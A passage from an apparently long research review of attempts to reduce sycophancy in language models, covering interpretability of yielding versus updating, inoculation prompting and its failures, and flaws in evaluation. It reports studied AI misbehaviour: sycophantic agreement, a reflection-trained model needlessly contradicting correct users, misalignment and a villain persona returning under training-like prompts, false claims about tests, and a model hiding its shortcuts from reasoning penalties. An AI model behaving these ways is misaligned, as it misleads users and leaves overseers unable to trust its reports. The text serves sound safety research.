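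The evidence also always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note it read would have a perfect updating rate. Some of the updating that training removed may therefore have come from accepting notes uncritically.

### Looking inside the models

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each network that drive the two changes. For each question they fixed the right answer and one particular wrong answer, and measured

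*m* = log [*P*(right answer) / *P*(wrong answer)]

which falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer. They then scored each neuron and each attention head, a unit that carries information between positions in the text, by how much it contributed to the movement of *m*:

score = average of (activation with the message − activation without it) × (change in *m* per unit of activation)

If a pressure message raises a neuron's activation by 2, and each unit of activation lowers *m* by 0.1, the neuron's score is −0.2. Scoring components this way, which is called attribution, produced one ranking for yielding and another for updating.

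Attribution only estimates effects, so the researchers checked its results by cross-patching. They ran the model without a follow-up message, but overwrote its top-ranked components with the activations those components had under pressure. They did the same for updating, using activations from the evidence runs. On PopQA, overwriting the top 5,000 components reproduced 63 to 85% of the movement in *m* that the real message had caused, while random sets of the same size reproduced almost none. The components therefore affect the behaviour they were chosen for. But cross-patching tested each behaviour separately, so it cannot show that the two share a mechanism.

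The evidence for shared machinery comes from comparing the two rankings. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons appeared in both, as did 26 to 35 of the top 50 heads. Across all the datasets, the top 5,000 neurons overlapped by 26 to 80%, compared with the 1 or 2% expected by chance.

The researchers also averaged the shift that each kind of message caused in a model's internal state, which gave one steering direction for yielding and another for updating. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, was between 0.40 and 0.84 in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Pushing a model away from yielding would therefore tend to push it away from updating too.

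Above-chance similarity in these comparisons is only weak evidence of shared machinery. The rankings do not distinguish components that push towards the right answer from those that push towards the wrong one, so neurons that help to produce any answer could appear in both. In three of the four models, the top neurons were most common in the final layer, where we would expect to find such neurons. Both steering directions also include the difference between a conversation with a follow-up message and one without, so some of their similarity may come only from the presence of a message. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to answer again, would have helped to separate these effects.

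Overlap only partly predicts where a model loses updating. In every model, the top 5,000 neurons overlapped least on PopQA and considerably more on EX-FEVER and AQuA, where the Llama models lost updating. But Gemma-3-4B kept updating on AQuA, where its overlap was 80%, and updated less on PopQA, where its overlap was 47%.

If the two directions are similar but not identical, removing the common part might allow a model to yield less without updating less. To test this, the researchers subtracted from each direction *v* the part that lies along the other direction *u*:

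*v*′ = *v* − [(*v* · *u*) / (*u* · *u*)] *u*

The researchers then steered the models on TruthfulQA by adding a multiple of the new direction to their activations. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. Separating the directions raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points (about five answers), and the two measures of updating rose by 4.5 points (about three answers) and 1.5 points (about one answer). These gains are weak evidence that steering can separate the behaviours, because the test set is small and choosing the best of several settings favours those that scored well by chance.

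### Sycophancy as in-context updating

A broader version of the view treats a user's opinion as one more piece of information in the prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy about facts happens when a model gives that opinion more weight than it deserves, and that the wish for approval explains less than researchers usually assume. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence endorsing a wrong answer, and varied the sentence's stated source. Four frontier models followed the claim more often when it was attributed to an expert or a textbook than when it was attributed to the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

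Some prompts also told the model that the user would see its answer, while others said that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases, and separate checks tested whether the models had understood who would read the answer. This is fairly good evidence that sycophancy about facts doesn't depend on the model expecting the user to react, but it doesn't rule out that training for approval helped create the habit.

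Models that resisted users also tended to resist other sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus might have been more confident in its answers, so the researchers also compared each model's behavior with and without prompts meant to reduce sycophancy and, for two smaller open models, with and without steering. The drop in following users correlated closely with the drop in following credible sources (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

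The causal test used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Shapira and colleagues estimated how much setting each weight *w* to zero would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic replies, using the approximation −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*. They excluded weights that seemed important for neutral questions and general instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest estimates. Each model has billions of weights. On new questions with the same kinds of user prompt, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. Zeroing a random selection of similar weights had no effect.

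The intervention also weakened useful corrections, although no examples of reliable sources were used to choose the weights. The researchers measured how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported. In Llama, the intervention reduced the effect of a user's wrong answer by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's right answer by 53%. In Qwen, the figures were 42% and 25%, so it weakened sycophancy more than useful corrections. Both models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

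When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new sycophancy examples gave 70 to 85% overlap, and a selection based on recalling facts gave far less than a third. These comparisons are more informative than one with chance, and they suggest that good and bad changes of mind share only part of their machinery. The intervention had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's poem.

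This is limited evidence about mitigations for two reasons. The experiment removed weights, whereas training might find a more selective change. Also, the "reliable sources" were only statements that a professor or a reference work favoured an answer, with no facts the model could examine. Following them may be sensible, but it is closer to trusting an authority than to weighing evidence.

### Whether the two behaviours must move together

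The results of training on both kinds of data count against a strict version of the view. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B kept 26.4 points of the original 32.9-point reduction in yielding, and its updating rose slightly, so the same network could yield less without updating less. But joint training was unreliable. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, one behaviour improved while another got worse.

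Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, attribute the problem to the training objective, not the network. If the preference labels never depend on whether a source is reliable, training can only make a model more or less willing to defer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted reliable sources 67% of the time and rejected sources no better than a coin toss 52% of the time. As they gave more weight to updating in training, its acceptance of reliable sources rose from zero to 97%, but its rejection of coin-toss sources fell from 85% to zero. Training had therefore removed a distinction the model could already partly make. When they made the right reply depend on the source's stated reliability, preference training led to the right decision 84% of the time. Their puzzles were artificial and gave reliability as a number, but the results suggest that shared machinery makes good and bad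 changes of mind rise and fall together by default, without making this unavoidable.

### Tuning only a few neurons or heads

Another possible solution is to change only the network components that cause sycophancy. Three studies of this approach report less sycophancy on at least some tests, but none measured whether a model still corrected itself when given evidence.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, identified the attention heads with the largest effect on apologetic replies and trained only those. With 64 heads tuned, Llama-2-13B kept 86.7% of its correct answers after a user challenged them, up from 18.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved almost as many correct answers but reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 33.9% to 25.3%, while tuning the selected heads raised it to 35.5%. Choosing which heads to tune accounted for only part of the gain,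 since models with 64 random heads tuned kept 74% of their correct answers on average.

Both of the study's sycophancy measures count only answers that were right at first, but its accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often the model corrected wrong ones. Before tuning, 49.0% of answers were right and the model kept 18.9% of those when challenged, or 9.2% of all answers. Accuracy after the challenge was 30.3%, so the remaining 21.1% must have been wrong answers that turned right, or about 41% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives 13% after tuning the selected heads and 5% after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the training data included examples of an assistant correcting its mistakes. The challenge contained no information, so many of the lost corrections may have been lucky guesses. But after tuning, the model was less likely to change its answer, whether that answer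 was right or wrong.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from steering, which adjusted a small set of attention heads while the model ran, without any training. Steering reduced the share of right answers that Llama-3.2-3B abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%. By the same calculation, the model still corrected about 22% of its wrong answers after a challenge, compared with 25% without steering. In Gemma-3-4B, the share of right answers abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4%, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose from about 24% to 39%. This selectivity would be a serious problem for the shared-machinery view if it held up when the user offered real evidence, but these challenges only expressed doubt.

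O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained about 3% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of two Gemma-2 models. They tested the models mainly on matters of opinion, and no test had a user reply to the model's answer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of sycophantic choices fell from 98.7% to 60.8% on philosophy questions but rose from 74.2% to 86.1% on political ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it rose from 50.2% to 79.6% on the political questions. Training only a few neurons therefore still increased sycophancy, the behaviour it was meant to reduce, on a related set of questions.

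## The view that training teaches the easiest way to satisfy the objective

A model is scored in training only on its replies to the training examples, so very different habits can earn the same score. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it agrees with a user who has proposed a wrong divisor. The model can avoid the penalty by working out the divisor and correcting the user, but also by contradicting every user, declining to discuss divisors, or answering too vaguely to take a position.

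Contradicting, declining and evading require no arithmetic, and most models already do all of them in some conversations. Training changes a model in small steps that each improve the score a little, so it tends to strengthen whichever high-scoring behavior is easiest to reach from where the model started. On this view, the harm depends on which shortcuts the data and the scoring allow. Being able to check the answer offers little protection, because a shortcut improves the score without any checking.

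Yang and Yeung's model fits this account, since it learned to defer more, or less, to every source when the preference labels ignored reliability.

Models also learn shortcuts on tasks where the prompt contains everything they need. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned the ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 2 or less. The model could have judged the sentiment from each review's text, but it came to rely on whether the review mentioned ambiance and lost accuracy on test reviews where the pattern was reversed. The biased examples in this experiment were not part of a mitigation, but mitigations also teach through examples, which can be biased in similar ways.

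### Inoculation on the greatest-common-divisor task

Inoculation prompting is a mitigation for training data that contain a flaw. Developers add to each training prompt an instruction that requests the flaw, fine-tune the model on the unchanged replies, and leave out the instruction when people use the model.

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation against sycophancy by training a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on 1,000 greatest common divisor problems. In each training example, the user proposes an answer and is always right. In one, the user proposes 32 as the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160, and the assistant praises the user's reasoning and then confirms the answer by repeated division. Ordinary fine-tuning on such examples teaches the model the method, but it also teaches the model to agree with the user. Wichers and colleagues therefore added an instruction such as "Behave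 as if the above solution is correct." to the training prompts, then tested the model without the instruction on users whose answers were wrong.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that asking for a flaw during training reduces it afterwards because the instruction makes the flawed reply less surprising. The loss on a reply is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives it. If we treat the whole reply as a single choice, the pressure to make it more likely is proportional to 1 − *P*. Suppose the model gives a flawed reply a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.1 and the pressure from 0.99 to 0.1, so there is much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

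Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula:

change in the trait without the instruction = *k* × (*T*\* − *T*ₛ)

Here *T*\* is the level of the trait that the training data reward, *T*ₛ is the level the original model shows when given the instruction, and *k* is the share of training's effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model shows a trait in 10% of replies, the instruction raises this to 90%, and the training data always show the trait. With *k* = 1, inoculated training raises the trait by 10 points, to 20%, while training without the instruction would raise it to 100%. The formula assumes that training fully reaches the rewarded level. In a test of traits such as brevity, playfulness and empathy, *k* was usually close to 1.

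The same test showed that inoculating a model against one trait can block another that overlaps with it. Inoculating a model against playfulness also stopped it from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. A model inoculated against brevity, however, still learned playfulness from the same examples almost as well as before.

Early results were encouraging. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They also tested their explanation by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish. A similar test with a character who writes in capitals had a weaker effect.

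Most of the divisor-task instructions that told the model the user was right made it agree less with mistaken users, both on that task and on others. Accuracy on divisor problems fell slightly in most cases. Small changes in wording mattered. For example, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but most did not reduce its agreement with wrong answers.

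That last result suggests that inoculation suppresses roughly what the instruction describes, and that the model's other habits determine the rest of the reply. Wichers and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of wrong answers the model endorsed, and measured ability on problems where the user proposed no answer. Neither score measures whether a model that stopped endorsing a wrong divisor then gave the right one.

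### Less agreement without more correction

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) examined what replaced the agreement, separating genuine corrections, which reject the false claim and give the right answer, from other replies that did not agree. It used a divisor test rebuilt to prevent shortcut learning, with 16 instructions for each of two positions in the prompt and four training runs with different random seeds. Placing the instruction after the user's message worked best. Compared with training without inoculation, agreement with false claims fell by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by 55.3 points for the most effective instruction. But the rate of genuine correction stayed below 0.6% in every condition.

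Whenever agreement fell by at least 10 points, other failures took its place, which the paper calls behavioural substitution. The model refused the task, gave no usable answer, or never took a clear position. Sometimes it seemed to disagree but kept the user's false answer or reasoning. A score that counted only agreement would have made the best instructions look like a large success.

This result bears on the proposed dividing line because a divisor problem is about as checkable as a task can be. If the checking view is right, a mitigation should do well here, at least if the model can carry out the method reliably under test conditions. A model that could not do the arithmetic would also fail to correct anyone, so the result is evidence against the checking view only to the extent that the model could do it.

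Corrections were rare in every condition, so inoculation apparently had few to remove. The result is a clear case of substitution but not of backfire, unless we count evasive replies as close to sycophancy. The training method helps explain the result, because no example in the original version of the task shows an assistant correcting a user, and inoculation leaves the replies unchanged. Inoculation can weaken the lesson that users are always right, but it doesn't show the model what to do when they are wrong.

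A small 2026 test on Qwen3-8B compared inoculation with reflection training, a technique adapted from work at Anthropic. In reflection training, researchers interrupt a conversation, ask the model what matters in the situation, and train it only on its answer to that question, not on a corrected reply to the user. After ordinary fine-tuning on divisor problems in which the user was correct, the model agreed with mistaken users 52.23% of the time. With inoculation, the rate was 5.19%. Applying reflection training to the already sycophantic model reduced its rate to 1.78%.

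The reflection-trained model contradicted users who were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the inoculated model and 13.2% for the model before any fine-tuning. It did better with users who were wrong, failing to contradict them 1.8% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the inoculated model. If 80% of users are right, total error is about 0.8 × 0.543 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 43.8% for the reflection-trained model and 0.8 × 0.147 + 0.2 × 0.052 = 12.8% for the inoculated one. The reflection-trained model was quicker to object and also worse at telling right users from wrong ones, with a signal-detection sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.0, compared with 2.7 for the inoculated model.

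This is severe overcorrection on a task where the model could in principle check the answer every time. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and one random seed. The sycophancy rates also exclude replies without a clear verdict, so they could leave out some of the evasive replies that *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found.

The shortcut view is consistent with both the evasive model and the contrary one, because evasion and contradiction are both easy ways to satisfy the objective. This is partly a weakness, since the view does not predict which one a mitigation will produce. It would make a firmer prediction if researchers first measured how often a model evades, refuses and contradicts, and then tested whether training strengthened whichever of these was already most common.

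### Behaviour that returns in contexts resembling training

A model can also satisfy the objective by keeping the unwanted behaviour and showing it only in some contexts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a behaviour conditionalised to a pattern if it is much stronger in prompts with that pattern than in a varied set of prompts without it. Inoculation encourages this because the instruction appears in every training prompt and is then removed. In the formula above, conditionalisation corresponds to a small *k*. Without the instruction, both the unwanted trait and whatever the developer wanted the model to learn seem to vanish.

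Riché and Warncke replaced the inoculation instruction with irrelevant text, such as a fact about honey, to see how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalisation. Across seven experimental set-ups, irrelevant text often suppressed at least one trait, in a few experiments as strongly as a real inoculation instruction. In the set-up with Spanish and capital letters, it had the opposite effect. Real inoculation instructions usually suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Each result came from a single training run, and Riché and Warncke still think that real inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

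On the divisor task, conditionalisation to arbitrary text is probably a minor factor, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did little to reduce sycophancy. When they put an inoculation instruction back at test time, the inoculated model still agreed with mistaken users about as often as a model trained without inoculation. In the small Qwen test, an instruction to agree raised the inoculated model's sycophancy from 11.9% to 97.4% and the reflection-trained model's from 0% to 37.4%, though some of that rise may come from the models simply following the instruction.

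Obedience cannot explain cases where the behaviour returns without any request for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three mitigations for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes it misbehave much more widely. The mitigations were mixing the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation. All three could make models look safe, or nearly safe, on standard questions.

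The misbehaviour came back when harmless prompts shared features with the training data. GPT-4o trained on data containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the requested format resembled the training examples. Later training on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, although requesting that format still raised the rate from about 0.1% to 0.41%. Inoculated models misbehaved under some prompts that were innocent or even opposite in meaning to the training instruction. The same prompts had no such effect on models trained on secure code.

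In one experiment, inoculation may have backfired. Some of the training data taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of a historical villain, and without inoculation the persona appeared in 31% of relevant replies. Most inoculated models almost never showed the persona by default, but they nearly always did when the prompt included the instruction used in training. That rate and the 31% come from different prompts, and changing the prompt also made the persona more or less common in models trained without inoculation. A different inoculation instruction produced a much narrower problem, in which the persona appeared only when the prompt's wording was very close to the instruction.

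With the training instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem, but neither change eliminated it.

Whether a prompt brings back an inoculated behaviour may depend more on the internal state it produces than on its wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, how closely a prompt's internal state matched that of the inoculated training context predicted the behaviour's return better than how closely the wording matched. The study covered two behaviours, and the evidence is correlational. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness in a related method, which teaches a model an invented word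 and uses that word in the inoculation instruction. Every related cue it tested raised the misalignment score, from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on questions similar to the training data.

Most of these experiments concern broad misalignment, not sycophancy, and the misbehaviour was usually rarer than it would have been without mitigation. But they give a reason to doubt tests that use only ordinary prompts, because a model that corrects a mistaken user in an ordinary conversation may still agree with the mistake when the conversation looks like its training data.

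### Teaching by showing what not to do

Developers might instead show a model examples of bad behaviour with a clear warning attached. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this with insecure code and a 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, 16.7% of the model's outputs contained the insecure patterns. That share rose to 83.3% after training on insecure code presented as normal, and to 76.7% after training on the same kind of code marked as something not to use.

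The percentages match counts of 5, 25 and 23 out of 30. If Enkhbayar tested only 30 outputs per condition, the study could have missed a fairly large benefit from the warnings. The rise from the original model is much harder to attribute to chance. Describing vulnerabilities in prose, without code, raised the share only to 33.3%, and training on explicitly secure code lowered it to 10%.

The model trained on warnings included a warning in all of its outputs. The easiest way to predict the training text was to reproduce both the warning and the code. Inoculation also labels bad examples, but it puts the label in the prompt, so the model is not trained to write it. This difference may explain why labelling helped with inoculation but hardly helped with warnings.

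The result suggests that supervised fine-tuning on transcripts of an assistant giving in to the user could make sycophancy more likely, even if each transcript is marked as a mistake. Preference training is safer in this respect because it explicitly lowers the probability of the rejected reply relative to the preferred one. No experiment here tested labelled examples of sycophancy, and larger models may make better use of warnings.

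Penalties can also fail to change a model's behaviour when they apply to what the model writes about that behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on written reasoning led a model to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

### Repairs to inoculation and their costs

Defenders of inoculation can point to a report, cited by Riché, Tan and colleagues in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), that it reduced broad misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production training. Riché, Tan and colleagues, among others, have also proposed repairs to the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared several of these repairs with its own method on a task about sports. In the table, leakage is the strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 1, under prompts that do not ask for it.

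| Method | Leakage, Qwen | Leakage, Gemma | Wanted trait kept, Qwen | Wanted trait kept, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| One fixed instruction | 0.285 | 0.194 | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Rephrased instructions | 0.645 | 0.220 | 71.7% | 23.2% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.321 | 0.220 | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Only part of the data inoculated | 0.137 | 0.124 | 96.2% | 77.0% |

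The fixed instruction greatly reduced leakage in these two models but also removed most of the wanted trait. In a third model, OLMo, leakage barely changed (0.425 before and 0.424 after).

Rephrasing the instruction many times makes it harder for a model to tie its behaviour to one piece of text. In Qwen, rephrasing restored much of the wanted trait but more than doubled the leakage. Riché and Warncke found the same trade-off in most of their set-ups. When they trained models on insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the benefit of inoculation.

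Inoculating only part of the data did much better. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) leave the inoculation instruction off examples that are clearly free of the unwanted trait, and train on those examples with varied ordinary prompts. This shows the model where the wanted trait should appear and where the unwanted one should not. Clean examples were enough at 5% of the data when repeated to make up 25% of training. Leakage was lower than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was distinguishable from zero in 33.

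This approach requires a filter that can recognise clean examples. If the filter passes bad examples as clean, the trait returns. Wrongly inoculating clean examples does little harm. The original instruction still triggers the trait, and adding some clean replies under that instruction weakens this effect but does not remove it.

Adapters replace the instruction with a small set of extra weights. Riché and colleagues first train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze them while a second set learns the task, and then discard the first set. Because the method does not depend on a prompt, it also worked in three set-ups where an instruction could not reliably produce the trait, including one with hate speech, which the model refused to write. Across nine set-ups, the simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits, and they returned unexpectedly in fewer cases than with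 inoculation prompting. But it kept less of the wanted trait, and versions that kept more also suppressed the unwanted trait less. The averages have wide confidence intervals, and the results in the table above are much less favourable.

Preventative steering pushes a model's internal activations towards the unwanted trait during training and stops when training ends. In Riché and colleagues' comparison, it worked in two of the three set-ups where instructions failed, though one version of the adapters suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly while keeping a similar amount of the wanted one. In a separate comparison on the divisor task, steering produced less sycophancy than inoculation prompting without reducing accuracy, but only when the steering direction was derived from prompts close to the task. A direction derived from more distant prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.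 Unlike an instruction, steering also requires access to the model's activations.

These repairs address leakage and the loss of wanted traits more directly than they address substitution. In the studies of adapters and partial inoculation, the wanted traits were things like writing in French or using technical terms. A model could keep these traits and still avoid telling a user that the divisor is wrong.

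## How an experiment can show that a mitigation backfired

Even if every number in these studies is correct, the mitigations may not have backfired. Almost any further training can lower a model's scores, whatever it teaches. A benchmark may count an answer as sycophantic when something other than the user's pressure changed it. The models that grade replies often disagree with each other. Test prompts may also differ so much from the training examples that the effect of a new format is mistaken for a change in what the model can do. Any of these problems could also hide a real backfire.

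### Harm from any further training

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every case tested. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, which set chance elements such as the order of the examples, and harmfulness increased each time.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models to misbehave and then trained them to answer consistently. Depending on the method, the consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 12 to 42% of runs. It may have backfired, but the result may also be general damage that training on unrelated data would have caused too. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish the two. However, two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) in 80% of runs, so the training did not make all behaviour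 worse.

A placebo training set can separate the effect of a mitigation from the effect of training in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs almost every harmful training set with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format but different replies. Across the 104 control models, behaviour shifted by an average of −0.023. One control, trained on harmless, secure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090. Comparing against a control usually made little difference, but for the secure-code model a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

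A placebo can also improve a model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a partly trained language model at random, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were right. They replaced the questions with random text and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training seems to have brought out an ability that the model already had.

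If a placebo such as training with random rewards improves sums but not trivia, a mitigated model that misses this gain will look worse than the placebo model on sums, even if the mitigation did no harm. Experiments therefore also need to compare both models with the untrained model. Random rewards don't always have such effects. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that they had little effect on how often a model trained to reason in Greek gave its answer in the requested format.

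The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping earlier often avoided misalignment with little loss of task performance. Only 5 of its 15 affected cases showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a test for one kind of damage can miss the other. Researchers should compare the mitigated and placebo models at several points in training and test for each kind of damage separately.

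### A control with the reward reversed

Another possible control is a second copy of the model trained on the same reward with its sign reversed. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used this design in *When AI Says It Feels* to study what happens when models learn to express feelings. They trained five small open models on 90 questions about things like the fear of death and the desire to continue existing. Each model wrote four answers to each question, and its original version scored them from 0 to 10 for how strongly they suggested will, feelings or subjective awareness.

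Training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The control copy had the opposite reward and learned to sound more like a machine. The researchers trained both versions with the same five seeds, so each pair started from identical weights, and did 50 training runs in total. The comparison controls for most of the effects of further training because both versions had the same questions and training method.

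All five models trained to express feelings scored 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points better than the reversed models on a sycophancy test, but 0.5 to 1.9 points worse on TruthfulQA. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that the training made models more robust to misleading users but less reliable on uncertain facts. The training aimed to relax a restriction on expressing feelings, so it was not a mitigation, but it shows that training on one subject can move two related measures of honesty in opposite directions.

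Most of the apparent gain in the sycophancy score may come from models stating their answers more plainly. The scoring program recognised only answers that matched set wordings, and the models trained to express feelings gave more of these. Among the recognised answers, the share that were correct differed between the two versions of every model by less than one point. The score also combines questions where the user is right, wrong or silent, so it could rise without the model resisting any mistaken users.

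The TruthfulQA loss is also hard to interpret without scores for the untrained models, because the reversed models may have become more truthful. For four of the five models, the researchers chose versions in which the model trained to express feelings had drifted further from the original than its control had. This drift could explain some of the loss, but probably not all of it, because the smallest model drifted less than its control and still had the largest loss.

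A model trained with a reversed reward would be a poor baseline for judging whether an anti-sycophancy mitigation backfired, because it would learn to flatter users. In the earlier invented example of backfire, the mitigated model sided with mistaken users on 55% of trivia questions, 13 points more than its control. If a reversed-reward model did so on 70%, using it as the baseline would make the same mitigation appear to lower the rate by 15 points.

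### Several causes behind one changed answer

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by scripting an objection and counting how often the model gives in, but the script may vary more than one thing at once. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards. SycEval had reported that the earlier objections caused more sycophancy and attributed the difference to timing.

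At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the early objection proposes an answer, but the later one only says that the model is wrong. Gupta and colleagues added a later objection that also proposes an answer, and measured how often the model's final answer matched the one the user supported. Proposing an answer raised this rate by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised the rate by 48.9 points. When both conditions named an answer, objecting early lowered the rate by 33.1 points. In the original comparison, these effects would have combined into a rise of about 16 points, all of it attributed to timing. The effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations of model and question format, but not in the two with Qwen3-4B. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B still followed early objections more often,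 by 20.2 points.

Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to answer concisely out of the user's objection and into the original question, without changing its wording. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to the objection 5.1 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Almost all of Llama's reduction came from cases where its first answer had been right, which is a reason to report those cases separately from cases where the user was correcting a mistake.

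These experiments varied the prompts rather than the training. A researcher who uses the same script before and after a mitigation can rule out a change of script as the cause of any difference. But scripts can still confound a comparison between kinds of task. If the trivia script names a wrong answer and the maths script only expresses doubt, any difference between the two tasks may come from the scripts rather than from whether the model can check the answer.

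Evaluating every model with the same script can still mislead, because training can change how a model responds to the format of the test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 models trained to reason in Greek did worse on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. This looked like forgetting, but the loss became a gain of 1.7 points when they asked for only the letter of the answer. Repeating the training would not have exposed the error, because all 12 models had shown the same misleading loss.

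### Judges that disagree

A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but researchers often use another language model to judge free-form replies. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used two such judges to study agents that work by typing commands into a computer. One agent, TMax-4B, was trained with a reward that depended only on whether its finished work passed the tests. This training reduced the agent's habit of retrying a failed step without fixing the cause according to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but increased it from 29.7% to 35.2% according to Qwen3.8-27B.

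The test used 16 attempts from each of 20 starting points, so the rise of 5.5 percentage points is about 18 of 320 attempts. It also involved only one trained version of the agent, whose reward did not target this habit. The result is weak evidence of harm, but it shows that the choice of judge can determine whether training appears to help.

The judges gave similar results for a larger change. Tian and colleagues trained another agent with a reward that penalised certain habits, including false claims about tests. These claims fell from 26.7% to 8.1% as judged by Gemini, and from 29.8% to 11.7% as judged by Qwen. Gemini had also supplied part of the reward during training, so the agent might have learned to satisfy Gemini in particular, but Qwen's similar result makes this less likely.

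Judges of sycophancy disagree fairly often. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), the two main judges differed on at least one label in 23.2% of single-turn cases, and a third judge decided the result. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared four judges on the same conversations and found that pairs disagreed on 10 to 22% of them, mostly where the model's position was ambiguous. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tested models as tutors, reports disagreement rates of 9.3% and 14.1%. Judges had the most difficulty with replies that combined empathy, hedging, partial agreement and correction.

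Judges' errors on hedged replies are a particular problem for studies of mitigations, because training against sycophancy may make models hedge more. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time both before and after training, but hedged replies rise from 10% to 50% of the total. If the judge misclassifies 15% of hedged replies as agreement and makes no other errors, measured sycophancy rises from 21.5% to 27.5%, an apparent backfire caused entirely by the judge's errors.

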